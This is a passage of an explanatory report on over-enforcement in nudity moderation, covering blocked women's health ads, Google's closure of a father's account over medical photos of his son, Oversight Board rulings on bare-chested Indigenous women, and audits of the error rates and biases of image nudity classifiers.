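Health organizations also have trouble with advertisements, even though Meta's advertising standard makes an exception for them. Tech.eu's *Stop censoring our bodies* (2025) reproduces an ad for a diagnostic tampon that Meta rejected for "adult nudity and sexual content".

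Other complaints concern single words. The Korean reporter 김 (2026), in *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?*, summarized a BBC story about a company that sells body pillows for pregnant women. Instagram removed its ad in January 2025, and Meta told the owner by phone that the problem was the word "pregnancy". The owner removed the word from product names and web addresses across the company's site, but Meta lifted the restriction only after ten months of talks. According to the same story, Instagram also removed a drawing of the vulva that the cancer charity Eve Appeal had posted to explain vulval cancer. Meta did not comment on that case, but said it allows women's health content and is consulting women's health organizations on how to improve its systems.

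Surveys suggest that these experiences are common among the people who work in the field:

- The Center for Intimacy Justice, an American advocacy group, surveyed nearly 160 women's health businesses and charities for a report published in early 2025. In Context's *Google, Meta, others accused of blocking health content*, nearly 70 percent of them had had ads rejected by Google, more than 60 percent had lost posts on Meta's platforms, and more than half had lost content on TikTok.
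- Heise's *Digital censorship of intimate health*, which reports on the same survey, adds that more than half of the respondents had seen ads rejected, age-restricted or quietly shown to fewer people.
- CensHERship, a British campaign, found in 2025 that 95 percent of the women's health creators it surveyed had experienced censorship in the past year, as Tech.eu reported. In October 2026 it put the figure at 96 percent of nearly 200 respondents.

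These percentages don't measure how often platforms reject health content in general, because campaign groups ran the surveys and people who have had an ad rejected are more likely to answer. Some samples were also small. Femtech World's *Women’s health content censored and blocked on social media* reports a CensHERship survey of 54 people, nine in ten of whom described some censorship. The 96 percent also includes people who believe that a platform reduced their reach, which they usually can't verify. The figures are more useful as evidence that the problem extends beyond Meta's classifier to several companies.

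More than half of the creators in the 2025 CensHERship survey said they now censor their own language. Some write "seggs" for "sex", use asterisks or emoji, or avoid a subject. This may make the filters worse at recognizing health content. Meta's fix for breast cancer posts works by reading the words on the picture, so a charity that disguises those words removes evidence that could keep its post from being taken down. The post also becomes harder to find for patients who search for the medical term.

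### The father whose account Google closed

These errors all involve pictures of adults, and the usual remedy is human review. A person did review a San Francisco father's pictures, but the outcome was much worse.

In August 2022, The New York Times published the story of a father it identified only as Mark. Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse* gives the sequence of events. In February 2021, Mark's small son had a painful infection. The family had booked a video appointment because of the pandemic, and a nurse asked for photographs for the doctor to see beforehand. Mark took them with his Android phone, and his wife sent them through the clinic's message system. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

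Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. It rejected his appeal. Without telling him, it had reported the pictures to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse that passes such reports to the police. The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in the account, including his messages, internet searches and location data. They concluded that no crime had occurred, and Mark learned of the investigation only when they wrote to him ten months later. He sent Google the police report and asked again for his account back, but Google refused.

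He lost his emails, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. His phone service was also with Google, so he lost his number and could no longer get the security codes he needed to log in to other companies' services. A second father, in Houston, had a nearly identical experience the same month, while he was buying a house. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Google flagged the two men within a day of each other, which may be a coincidence or a sign of a fault in the system at that time.

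Google says on its help pages that it looks for child abuse images in two ways. Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and an AI classifier looks for abuse images that nobody has reported before. The classifier almost certainly flagged the fathers' photographs, because a new photograph could hardly match an image already in a database. Gizmodo's article nevertheless emphasizes PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool. Google says that a person reviews every newly identified image before the company acts, and the Times reported that human moderators judged the fathers' pictures to be violations.

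When the story came out, Google defended its process in a statement to Gizmodo. It said that it follows American law in defining child sexual abuse material, that specialists check flagged images, and that they consult pediatricians so they can recognize when a user may be seeking medical advice. It added that it reviews each appeal and restores accounts closed in error. Google did not explain why the police finding made no difference to Mark's case. One possible reason is that the police looked for a crime, while Google checks whether an image violates its own policy, which also covers sexualized portrayals of children more broadly. If that was the reason, no police report could have cleared Mark with Google.

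### How often does this happen?

Google filed more than 600,000 reports and disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021, according to *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Nobody outside the company knows how many of those accounts belonged to people like Mark.

The best official numbers cover only messaging and email in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), 297 users appealed to Google against an account suspension in 2023, and 10 got their accounts back. Of the 216 who appealed in 2024, 19 did. Google upheld more than 90 percent of its decisions in both years. It may usually be right, since people who do share abuse images also have every reason to appeal, but it is equally possible that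 innocent people can't prove their innocence to a reviewer who has seen only the picture.

Google reported error rates of 1.14 percent in 2023 and 0.54 percent in 2024, but these cover only hash matching, not the AI classifier that finds new images. Google also counts a flag as an error only if one of its human reviewers disagrees with it. The reviewer in Mark's case agreed, so by that method the flag would have counted as correct. Hash matching can also be less accurate than these rates suggest. EFF cites 75 LinkedIn accounts reported to EU authorities in late 2021 because of matches with known images, of which manual review confirmed only 31.

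### Why an exemption for medicine is hardest here

American law does not make every picture of a naked child illegal. The federal definition of child pornography requires sexually explicit conduct, which includes a "lascivious" display of the genitals. An ordinary medical photograph isn't lascivious, so it is legal in principle, but it can be hard to establish that a particular picture is medical.

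The Brazilian post's purpose was clear from its title, labels and color. The father's pictures had no captions, and the proof that he took them for a doctor was in the clinic's message system, which Google couldn't see. The law professor Kate Klonick told the Times that it is hard to account for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it. Google could look for context in the rest of the account, and EFF says Google employees did go through Mark's whole collection of family pictures. Checking the purpose more carefully therefore also intrudes further into an innocent family's life.

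An adult who posts a picture of her own breast can explain it herself. When the picture shows a small child, a parent has to explain it, and the parent is also the person under suspicion. Some abusers are parents, and any of them could claim to have taken a picture for a doctor. Meta found that people write "breast cancer" on pornography to get it past its filter, and the same trick would work with a medical exemption for pictures of children. Deceiving Meta's filter puts a naked adult on Instagram, but deceiving Google's may leave a child with an abuser.

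Federal law also requires companies to report apparent abuse images that they find, and they can be fined for knowingly failing to do so. It doesn't require them to search for such images.

These reasons justify a very low threshold for sending a picture to a specialist. Suppose a company considers a missed abuse image a thousand times as harmful as a needless check. By the threshold formula from the first section, it should check any picture with a probability of abuse above about 0.1 percent. Closing an account for good requires a higher threshold, because it harms an innocent user far more than a needless check does. Once detectives have searched everything in an account and found no crime, the probability of abuse should also be much lower than when the only evidence was a classifier's result for a single picture.

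EFF goes further. It wants companies to stop scanning private files and to use end-to-end encryption, which would prevent them from reading what users send and store. That would have spared both fathers, but it would also stop the detection of real abuse images. The European Commission credits voluntary scanning with helping to identify and rescue victims. EFF would rely instead on better reporting tools, metadata analysis and police searches with a warrant. These methods work best when somebody already suspects abuse, and when a child is abused at home, there may be nobody who suspects it.

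Less drastic changes would affect what happens after a photo is flagged. Google could accept a letter from the clinic, or let people download their other files while it investigates. Its help page now lists milder penalties than closure, including an educational warning and the loss of particular services. Google also promises that a reviewer will reconsider a rejected appeal if the user sends more information, but it closes any appeal after the second. Publicity has worked better so far. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes a December 2022 follow-up story about a mother in Colorado whose account Google restored after four months, once the Times had asked about it. Neither father got his account back, though one recovered some of his data from what Google had given the police.

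## Bare-chested women in customary dress: rulings by Meta's Oversight Board

Breast cancer charities can cite a written exemption in Meta's nudity rule if their posts are removed, but the rule has no exemption for women whose customary dress leaves their breasts bare. Meta sometimes allows pictures of these women under internal guidance that users can't read and most of its reviewers can't apply.

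In January 2023, before it had a case about women in customary dress, the Oversight Board warned of the "severe impact" of Meta's nudity rule on communities where women traditionally go bare-chested. The warning was part of a ruling on Instagram pictures of a transgender and non-binary couple who had posed bare-chested with their nipples covered, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Gender identity and nudity* (2024). The Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, published in June 2025, covers four posts showing bare-chested Indigenous women.

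### The four posts

| Post | How Meta came to review it | Meta's final decision | The Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of two Himba women in Namibia (Instagram, July 2024) | A nudity classifier removed it, and a person confirmed this on appeal | Removed | Restore |
| Video of a Himba man dancing, with bare-chested women behind him (Instagram, July 2024) | A nudity classifier flagged it twice, and a person then removed it | Removed | Restore |
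| Picture of Yanomami women, posted by a Brazilian political party (Instagram, March 2023) | A user reported it, a classifier flagged it for graphic violence, and a person removed it for nudity | Restored as newsworthy | Leave up |
| Photograph of a woman holding a child, posted by a German newspaper (Facebook, May 2023) | A user reported it, and two reviewers found a violation | Left up as an exception | Remove |

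The classifier flagged the dance video and sent it for human review, but the video's priority was too low for anyone to look at it. The classifier flagged it again after its views or interactions had increased, and this time a reviewer removed it.

Experts told the Board that neither the Himba nor the Yanomami, who live in the Amazon rainforest in Brazil and Venezuela, regard nudity as inherently sexual. Among the Himba, body paint and ornaments express a connection with ancestors. Both Himba posts named the people they showed, and the photograph's caption also gave the location.

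The German post advertised an article about an American journalist's visit to a Mayan village in Mexico. The Maya have no tradition of nudity, and the picture apparently showed a Karo woman from Ethiopia.

### An exemption that only specialists can apply

Meta can keep up a post that breaks its rules under either of two allowances. Under the "newsworthiness" allowance, it weighs the public interest in the post against the risk of harm. It applies the "spirit of the policy" allowance when a rule's wording and its purpose lead to different results. Under Meta's internal guidance on the second allowance, decisions about Indigenous nudity depend on whether the nudity is customary and socially acceptable in the group, and whether the people pictured would be at risk. Regional teams supply the local knowledge.

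Only Meta's policy specialists can grant either allowance, and they see a post only if someone refers it to them. Meta doesn't instruct ordinary reviewers to look for posts that might qualify, so the reviewer who confirmed the removal of the Himba photograph was following instructions. The removal was overblocking under Meta's internal guidance, which, as the Board read it, allows the picture, but not under the public rule, which forbids it.

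The two posts that reached the specialists came from accounts in "cross-check", a Meta program that gives selected accounts extra review. Meta still removed the Brazilian party's post at first, and restored it because the party contacted someone it knew at the company. The people who posted the Himba pictures had only the ordinary appeal, in which another reviewer applied the same rule. Meta acknowledged to the Board that granting allowances this way can lead to unequal enforcement.

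It is reasonable to leave the final decision to specialists, because a reviewer in another country with a long queue is unlikely to know what Himba women wear or whether a picture misrepresents it. But that doesn't explain why reviewers can't send specialists the picture.

The Board suggested that reviewers look for simple signs, such as hashtags, location tags, body paint, feathers or ceremonial objects, and pass posts with these signs to specialists. People could abuse this by adding a Himba hashtag to pornography, just as they add the words "breast cancer" to it. The hashtag would help them less, because it would only send the picture to a specialist, who could still remove it.

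That suggestion was not one of the Board's formal recommendations, which Meta must answer. The only formal recommendation was that Meta publish the exemption, and it expressly kept the decision with specialists. If Meta did only that, a Himba woman could read that her photograph may be allowed, but a classifier could still remove it, and she would be no more likely than before to reach someone who could restore it.

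### Did the women consent?

Meta removed the Himba posts mainly because nothing showed that the women had agreed to have their images shared. It also saw a greater risk that viewers would sexualize the women. The history of photography partly supports this caution. Colonial-era photographers sold pictures of bare-breasted women to buyers in Europe, and the French postcards that passed as ethnography show how easily a cultural label can disguise sexualized images. Even if a traveler's Instagram post is respectful, the woman in it often has no way of knowing where her picture went.

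Meta inferred consent largely from who had posted the picture. It assumed that a newspaper's photograph was taken with the woman's consent and the understanding that it would be distributed. It did not assume this for pictures posted by private individuals or by the Brazilian party, whose post it allowed only as news.

The Board instead looked for signs of consent in the posts. The two Himba women face the camera at close range, and the same user had posted other photographs together with them. The dance was apparently a public performance, filmed from nearby. The Board also argued that where going bare-chested is an accepted custom, Meta should treat the custom as implicit consent, especially if members of the community share the picture.

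This last step is the weakest part of the ruling. A woman who goes bare-chested in her village has agreed to be seen by the people around her, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to be seen on Instagram. The Board itself conceded that consent to a photograph isn't always consent to its distribution. Facing the camera shows only that she knew about the photographer, as did the sitters in many colonial portraits, because the photographer had posed them. The pictures of the women with the user who shared them are better evidence, though still not of consent to publication. The Board considered submissions from Meta and the two users who appealed, advice from outside experts and three public comments, but its decision cites no statement from any of the women in the pictures.

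The argument from cultural expression is much stronger when the community itself posts the images, and none of these four posts came from the community shown. *Indigenous creators are clashing with YouTube’s and Instagram’s sensitive content bans* (2024) describes how Diamantha Aweti Kalapalo, from the Xingu reservation in Brazil, posted a video of a funeral in her own village on YouTube in 2016. In the video, men played long ceremonial flutes, and two women followed them in necklaces and loincloths. YouTube soon removed it under its child safety policy, which also bans sexually explicit content. Such removals are common for Brazilian Indigenous creators, some of whom hope to earn a living from their videos.

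A total ban treats Kalapalo the same as a stranger who takes pictures. It protects women from people who would publish their pictures without asking, but it also stops women who want to publish their own. The Board noted that the ban would remove pictures of bare-chested women in both daily life and political activity, whoever posted them.

Meta's other reason, besides consent and dignity, was the sensitivity of users. The Board gave this little weight, citing a United Nations committee's view that limits on speech to protect morals must not derive from a single tradition. A minority went further and held that "community sensitivity" can't justify a restriction unless it clearly serves public morals, which they thought nobody had shown here.

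### The photograph of the Karo woman

The Board split over the German newspaper's post. The majority wanted it removed because it misrepresented the woman's culture. The post used her to illustrate Mayan parenting, in an article that never mentioned the Karo, and the majority thought the newspaper had probably known that she wasn't Mayan. The majority also saw a risk of clickbait and held that Meta had been wrong to treat publication by a news outlet as decisive evidence of consent.

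The minority replied that nudity is customary among the Karo, who have allowed many other photographs, so Meta could presume consent. It argued that the newspaper had relied in good faith on a picture agency, and that nobody had evidence of a worse motive. It also argued that Mayan people had no privacy at stake, since the picture showed none of them. The minority considered the mix-up a minor mistake that did not reduce the public interest in the article.

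The majority is right that a license from an agency is weak evidence of what the woman agreed to. But by its own reasoning, the same photograph might have stayed up next to an article about the Karo, where just as many strangers could have seen her breasts. The removal therefore did more to protect the accurate portrayal of her people than to protect her privacy. Accurate portrayal is worth protecting, but a different picture or a corrected caption would also have protected it.

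The ruling gives Meta a usable principle that a picture should show a real custom and the words around it should not distort that custom. Neither condition depends on the poster being famous or the subject being newsworthy. A classifier that processes only the image can't check the second condition, because the photograph of the Karo woman would look the same beside either article.

The Board suggested extending its approach to ceremonies such as the Reed Dance in Eswatini, where some women are bare-chested. This would be difficult because many of the dancers are under 18, and Meta's separate and much stricter rule on child nudity would apply to them.

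### Why paintings are easier

The art exemption in Meta's nudity rule covers Paul Gauguin's paintings of bare-breasted Tahitian women. It would also cover a painting that a visitor to Namibia copied from the photograph of the two Himba women.

As with Meta's rule on art generally, the justification is consent, since a painting seldom has a living subject who can object. That argument fails for a painted portrait of a living person, who has as much reason to object as the Himba women would. It also doesn't justify banning old photographs whose subjects, like Courbet's model, are dead.

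### Meta's response and the 2026 ruling

Meta agreed to restore the two Himba posts and remove the German one within seven days. On an exemption for customary dress, it said in August 2025 that it would "explore updates" to the rule and was assessing whether they were feasible (*Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, 2025). In its next progress report, which Turner (2026) announced in March in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta listed the work as in progress and gave no date. It was also still considering how to explain the "spirit of the policy" allowance to the public, as the Board had asked in an earlier case. In late November 2026 the published nudity rule still had no such exemption for customary dress.

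Meta's error figures may not count removals like that of the Himba photograph as mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision", its measure of over-enforcement, at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. But if Meta checks removals against the instructions it gives to ordinary reviewers, the removal of the Himba photograph counts as correct. According to the same report, Meta now uses large language models against nudity on Facebook, and nudity's share of views there has fallen. Without an exemption for pictures like the Himba photograph, better enforcement of the rule would remove more of them.

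The Oversight Board's 2026 ruling *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* is only indirectly relevant here, as a case of over-enforcement that involved neither nudity nor customary dress. Meta had removed two videos in which women filmed men harassing them on buses, one in India and one in Brazil. In the Brazilian video, the man holds his genitals through his clothes. Meta restored both videos with an age limit and a warning screen after the Board selected them, and the Board overturned the original removals.

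The Indian video shows that specialists can misapply an exemption reserved for them. Meta's written rule on sexual exploitation allowed the video because it raised awareness and did not identify the victim. Ordinary reviewers looked at it three times before it reached the policy specialists, who also got it wrong. A better route to the specialists would therefore help the Himba posts only if the specialists applied the exemption correctly.

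The Board also asked Meta to add an awareness-raising exemption to the nudity rule, whose introduction mentions the idea but whose detailed rules give no criteria for it. Meta had replied that its specialists could already grant a newsworthiness allowance. The new exemption might cover the Yanomami post about illegal mining, but probably not the Himba photograph, which Meta considered a personal post. The Board had argued in 2025 that bare-chested women shouldn't have to serve an educational purpose to appear online.

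### Photographs in museum archives

Ten years before the Himba ruling, Facebook removed a photograph that Brazil's Ministry of Culture had posted to mark the country's national day for Indigenous people. Leal's *Brazil Culture Minister to sue Facebook over censored photo* (2015) reports that it was a 1909 picture by Walter Garbe of two Botocudo people, an Indigenous group. Social Songbird's *Facebook vs Brazil* (2015) explains that it showed a man and a woman, both bare-chested, and came from a public web archive of historical photographs. Facebook restored it after the ministry threatened to sue.

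The ministry accused Facebook of imposing its own standards on Brazil and violating the country's right to self-determination, according to Graphic Online's *Brazil to sue Facebook for blocking photo of indigenous woman from 1909*. It also cited Brazil's constitution and a UNESCO convention on cultural diversity. These arguments concern the rights of the Brazilian state, not whether the descendants of the Botocudo, who include today's Krenak people, wanted the picture on Facebook.

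A museum's permission to show an image usually means that the museum owns the print or controls the rights, and it gives a platform good evidence that the purpose isn't pornographic. But it can't replace the consent of a woman whom a photographer posed in 1909. The Board's majority took a similar view of the Karo photograph, which came from a picture agency and had appeared in a newspaper.

Harvard's Peabody Museum held daguerreotypes, an early kind of photograph, that the scientist Louis Agassiz had commissioned in 1850 of enslaved people in South Carolina. They include a woman named Delia, stripped to the waist. She was forced to undress, so an exemption for customary dress would not apply, though a classifier would detect bare breasts just as it would in the Himba photograph. Tamara Lanier, who says she is descended from Delia's father, sued Harvard over its use of the pictures. In 2022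 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected her claim to own them but allowed her to sue for emotional distress. Harvard settled in 2025 and agreed to give the pictures to a museum of African American history in South Carolina.

A platform could reasonably accept a museum's word that an archive photograph isn't pornography and stop removing it for nudity, while still letting the people shown, or their descendants, object. The Board proposed something close to this for Indigenous communities, with appeals that would let them ask Meta to restore a picture or take one down. The platform would then have to decide who speaks for a community, and members may disagree. Museums face the same difficulty, but their curators can spend months on a single collection.

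## Three nudity classifiers tested on paintings and photographs

The museum posts, cancer leaflets and Himba photographs show that filters make mistakes, but not how often. In 2024 Riccio and colleagues measured error rates by running more than 6,000 pictures through three nudity classifiers that anyone can download. Many of the errors come from the surface features that such programs rely on, which have changed a good deal since the 1990s.

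### Counting skin pixels

The earliest detectors searched for skin. Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler (1996), in *Finding Naked People*, reported a program that found 52 percent of the nudes in a small test set, and 60 percent of the pictures it marked were nudes. Forsyth and Fleck (1999), in *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes*, tested a later version on 565 nudes and 4,289 other pictures.

The later program works in two stages. It first marks areas with little texture and a color between the red of blood and the yellow-brown of melanin, the pigment in skin. If these areas cover at least 30 percent of the picture, it searches them for shapes like cylinders and tries to join these into limbs, and the limbs into hips or a trunk with thighs. It reports a nude only if it can build such a group. The skin stage alone flagged 79 percent of the nudes and 11 percent of the other pictures. Adding the shape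 stage lowered these figures to 43 and 4 percent.

Many things are the color of skin, including wood, desert sand and bread. The program flagged 12 of 20 sampled stock photographs of desserts as containing nudes. Forsyth and Fleck concluded that skin color alone produced too many false positives to be a useful tool.

Developers kept building filters that count skin pixels anyway. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (Emon, 2020) describes one simple enough to work through by hand. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel counts as skin if its red value is above 95, green above 40 and blue above 20. Red must also be the highest of the three and exceed green by more than 15, and the hue and saturation must fall within fixed ranges. If the program finds no face, it flags a picture when skin covers more than 38 percent of it. If it finds a face, it flags the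 picture when the face makes up less than 15 percent of the visible skin.

Some made-up but realistic colors show what the rule does:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Does it count as skin? |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin in daylight | 224, 172, 140 | Yes |
| Dark brown skin in shade | 85, 55, 40 | No, because red is below 95 |
| Ochre paint on a wall | 204, 153, 102 | Yes |
| White marble | 230, 225, 215 | No, because red exceeds green by only 5 |
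| Any gray in a black-and-white photograph | 128, 128, 128 | No, because red equals green |

The rule would find no skin on a marble Venus in neutral light, and it would flag a painting of sand dunes. It would also treat two people in the same pose differently because of their complexion or the lighting. Emon acknowledges that color-based detection fails on black-and-white pictures but considers them rare in apps, although they aren't rare in the history of art photography.

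Fleck and Forsyth, who developed the 1990s program, knew about some of these problems. In *Naked People Skin Filter*, they explain that the filter can miss shiny highlights on skin because they turn nearly white, and that it assumes roughly white light. They describe their test set as "heavily biased towards white females", though they used other pictures to tune the filter for other complexions.

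Body size can also change the result of Emon's rule. Suppose two women wear the same bikini and their faces each fill 10,000 pixels. One shows 50,000 pixels of skin below the neck, so her face is 16.7 percent of her visible skin and the rule allows the picture. The other is larger and shows 60,000 pixels, so her face is only 14.3 percent and the rule flags the picture. Riccio and colleagues also criticize skin ratios in general because they can misclassify people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies.

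Researchers still use skin ratios. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures how much skin AI-generated people show, with software that separates body skin, face, clothes and hair. It uses a separate classifier to determine whether an image is sexual.

### What a neural network learns instead

Most current nudity classifiers are neural networks. Developers collect pictures, label each one as safe or unsafe, and adjust the network until its scores match the labels. The network uses whatever patterns separate the two groups. With varied training pictures, it can handle shade, dark skin and black-and-white film far better than a handwritten color rule can. But the patterns may have little to do with nudity, and they are hard to inspect.

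In 2018 the artist Tom White exploited this by using neural networks trained on adult pictures to guide the making of abstract prints, keeping the shapes that raised the networks' scores. One of the prints, *Mustard Dream*, looks to a person like a few colored curves. Bailey (2018), in *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship*, reports that Tumblr flagged it as adult content and that Amazon's detector gave it 92.4 percent for "explicit nudity". White also scored 20,000 prints from New York's Museum of Modern Art, and *Mustard Dream* ranked above all of them, with Mel Ramos's *Tobacco Rose* (1965) second. Because White designed the print to fool such programs, it can't show how they treat ordinary pictures.

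Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. Researchers had used these classifiers to clean image collections or to check AI-generated images. The test photographs were all safe for work. About 11,000 came from web pages, and another 11,600 showed everyday scenes. A comparison set of 11,685 pictures contained no people.

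LAION, a group that publishes image collections for AI research, released the classifier that made the largest errors alongside one of its collections. The classifier flagged only one of the 11,685 pictures without people, but it flagged 18.5 percent of the web photographs showing women and 0.7 percent of those showing men. For everyday scenes, the figures were 5.1 and 0.8 percent. The other two classifiers also flagged women more often, though one of them flagged women and men at nearly the same rate in everyday scenes. Most of the women were doing harmless things such as eating, playing sports or posing for the camera.

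To find out which parts of a picture raised the score, Leu and colleagues hid random patches and recorded how the result changed. For LAION's classifier, the most influential area was usually a face, mostly a woman's. In one picture, the woman's face mattered most even though the man beside her showed far more bare skin. If the classifier's unsafe training pictures were mostly of women, it could have learned to treat a woman's face as a sign of pornography, but the developers have published too little about those pictures to confirm this. Hands and people eating also triggered false positives, and one program reacted to sausages and the holes in donuts.

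All three programs flagged light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people. Among the web photographs, LAION's classifier flagged 8.4 percent of those showing light-skinned people and 1.9 percent of those showing dark-skinned people. The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample had about eight times as many pictures of light-skinned people. The gap also doesn't mean that the programs work better for dark skin. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how many unsafe pictures the programs missed, partly because they had no reliable set of such pictures and partly for ethical reasons. A program that flags dark-skinned people less often would produce fewer false positives for them but might also miss more pornography.

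LAION's classifier also flagged younger people more often, marking 12.3 percent of the web photographs of people aged 15 to 29 and 3.5 percent of those aged 30 to 64. All three programs also flagged pictures of babies in diapers.

The audit included no art, but its result also matters for paintings. Most nudes in the Western tradition are women, so a classifier that responds to women's faces would give them a high score based on the face alone.

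### The experiment on art

Riccio and colleagues presented their experiment at a workshop on AI and the visual arts. They tested the three programs compared in the first section: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 and Bumble's Private Detector. All three are neural networks that take only the picture as input.

The researchers assembled three sets of pictures. The first, from Don't Delete Art, had 143 works by almost 80 contemporary artists, all removed by platforms between 2016 and 2023. About two thirds of these were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The second was the 3,173 WikiArt nudes, with four times as many pictures of women as of men. The third was the 3,043 pornographic pictures from 15 Reddit forums. The researchers chose pictures posted after October 2022 because the classifiers were unlikely to have trained on them.

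They counted every artwork as safe, so any flag on the first two sets was a false positive. The table adds approximate counts, worked out from the published percentages:

| Classifier | Censored works flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% (50) | 8.0% (254) | 4.2% (128) |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% (68) | 35.8% (1,136) | 5.3% (161) |
| Private Detector | 21.5% (31) | 7.4% (235) | 27.8% (847) |

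Private Detector had the fewest false positives on both sets of art, but Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive toward nudity in general, not better at telling art from pornography. NudeNet flagged about 19 more WikiArt nudes than Private Detector but missed about 719 fewer pornographic pictures. Few platforms would choose Private Detector on those figures unless they cared much more about contemporary art, where it flagged about 19 fewer of the 143 works than NudeNet did.

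The programs also disagreed often. All three flagged 81 of the WikiArt nudes and all three passed 1,921, so whether the other 1,171 (37 percent) were flagged depended on which program a platform used. For the censored works the share was 58 percent, with all three flagging only 5 and passing 55. If the programs were measuring a real difference between art and pornography, even a subtle one, they should have agreed more often.

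All three did significantly worse on the censored works than on WikiArt. The researchers couldn't say why. Photographs may look more like pornography than paintings do, or some famous WikiArt pictures may have been in the programs' training data. Don't Delete Art also collects only works that a platform has already removed, so the set leaves out contemporary nudes that were never taken down. The error rates of 21.5 to 47.9 percent therefore reflect difficult pictures and probably overstate how often the programs get contemporary nudes wrong as a whole.

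### Women, old masters and Zinaida Serebriakova

NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of WikiArt's female nudes and 5.5 percent of its male nudes, while Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent. The difference between the sexes was statistically significant for both classifiers. OpenNSFW2 flagged women and men at nearly equal rates, 35.0 and 35.7 percent, but among works from 1800 to 1850 it flagged 45.5 percent of female nudes and 55.7 percent of male nudes. Bias against women is therefore common in these classifiers but not inevitable, although OpenNSFW2 flags too many works to be a good model for others.

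Of the 81 nudes that all three programs flagged, 75 showed at least one woman. About 80 percent of the pictures in the set show women, so an unbiased selection would have included about 65. The separate rates for men and women are better evidence of bias than this count.

The classifiers generally flagged older paintings more often. OpenNSFW2 flagged 50.8 percent of female nudes from before 1800 and 20.6 percent of those from after 2000. NudeNet's rate was highest for 1800 to 1850, at 13.4 percent. Painters of those periods tended to model flesh smoothly and realistically, while many twentieth-century painters flattened or distorted it, so the older pictures are probably closer to photographs in the features a network detects. The study didn't test this explanation and left comparisons between artistic movements to future work.

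Differences between individual artists fit this pattern. The set included 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, a Russian painter of the early twentieth century, and all three programs flagged 11 of them. At the average rate, they would have flagged one or two. Of Amedeo Modigliani's 54 works, all three flagged only 3. Serebriakova painted nudes naturalistically, whereas Modigliani's have long necks, mask-like faces and strong outlines. The 81 works came from 50 artists, and picking out the most extreme one afterward exaggerates any pattern, but 11 instead of one or two is too many to be chance. The difference could still reflect poses or models that Serebriakova painted repeatedly, as much as style.

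Composition may matter too. In the five censored works that all the programs flagged, the body tends to be in the center with little around it. The 55 that passed usually contain more objects or other artistic elements, and the researchers found them no less explicit. Five works are too few to prove much. But Forsyth and Fleck noted in 1999 that the people in pornographic pictures usually fill most of the frame, so a network trained on such pictures could easily learn that layout, which a life study against a plain studio wall shares, as a sign of pornography.

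### Why retraining didn't help the censored works

Riccio and colleagues tried to improve all three classifiers by retraining them on most of the WikiArt and Reddit pictures. They kept 145 pictures from each set for testing, along with all 143 censored works. For NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, they changed only the last layer, which turns the features the network has found into a decision. For Private Detector, they continued the training.

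On the WikiArt and Reddit pictures that they had kept back, all three improved to more than 95 percent correct. On the censored works the results were poor:

| Classifier | Censored works passed before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 57.9% |

The researchers concluded that the image alone may not contain enough information to tell these artworks from pornography. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the art in the training data came entirely from WikiArt and the pornography from Reddit. The easiest way to separate those two sources is to tell paintings from recent photographs, which doesn't help determine whether a nude photograph is art. Private Detector's sharp decline fits this explanation, since two thirds of the censored works are photographs or look like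 them. Retraining on several thousand contemporary art photographs would have been a fairer test, but the researchers knew of no larger collection of censored art than the one they had.

LAION's developers had taken a similar shortcut. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), they used safe pictures from WikiArt as examples of a "drawing" category, which their classifier treated as safe. One version caught 96.45 percent of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of the safe ones. Training on such examples may lead a network to treat brushwork as harmless. That would help a museum advertise a Titian, but not the photographers whom Instagram has been removing.

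### How CLIP sorts pictures by description

The researchers then tried CLIP, a different kind of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns from pairs of pictures and captions. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point in a shared space. Training moves the points of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so a photograph of a dog ends up near the words "a photo of a dog". The version in this experiment had trained on about two billion pairs from LAION's collection.

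CLIP can sort pictures into categories without any further training, by these steps:

1. The researchers wrote ten short descriptions. Five were for art, including "Fine Art Nudity" and "Human Form in Art", and five for pornography, including "Obscene Nudity" and "Adult Material".
2. CLIP turned each description into a point with 640 coordinates.
3. It turned the picture into a point in the same space.
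4. The program compared the picture's point *a* with each description's point *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). This equals 1 when both points lie in the same direction from the origin, and falls as the directions diverge.
5. The descriptions voted, and closer ones had more weight. If the art descriptions outweighed the others, the picture was safe.

If there were only two descriptions, and a photograph had a similarity of 0.27 to "Nude Art" and 0.24 to "Porn", the program would call it safe. The researchers tried sets of two, four, six, eight and all ten descriptions, always half safe and half unsafe, and the results improved as the sets grew.

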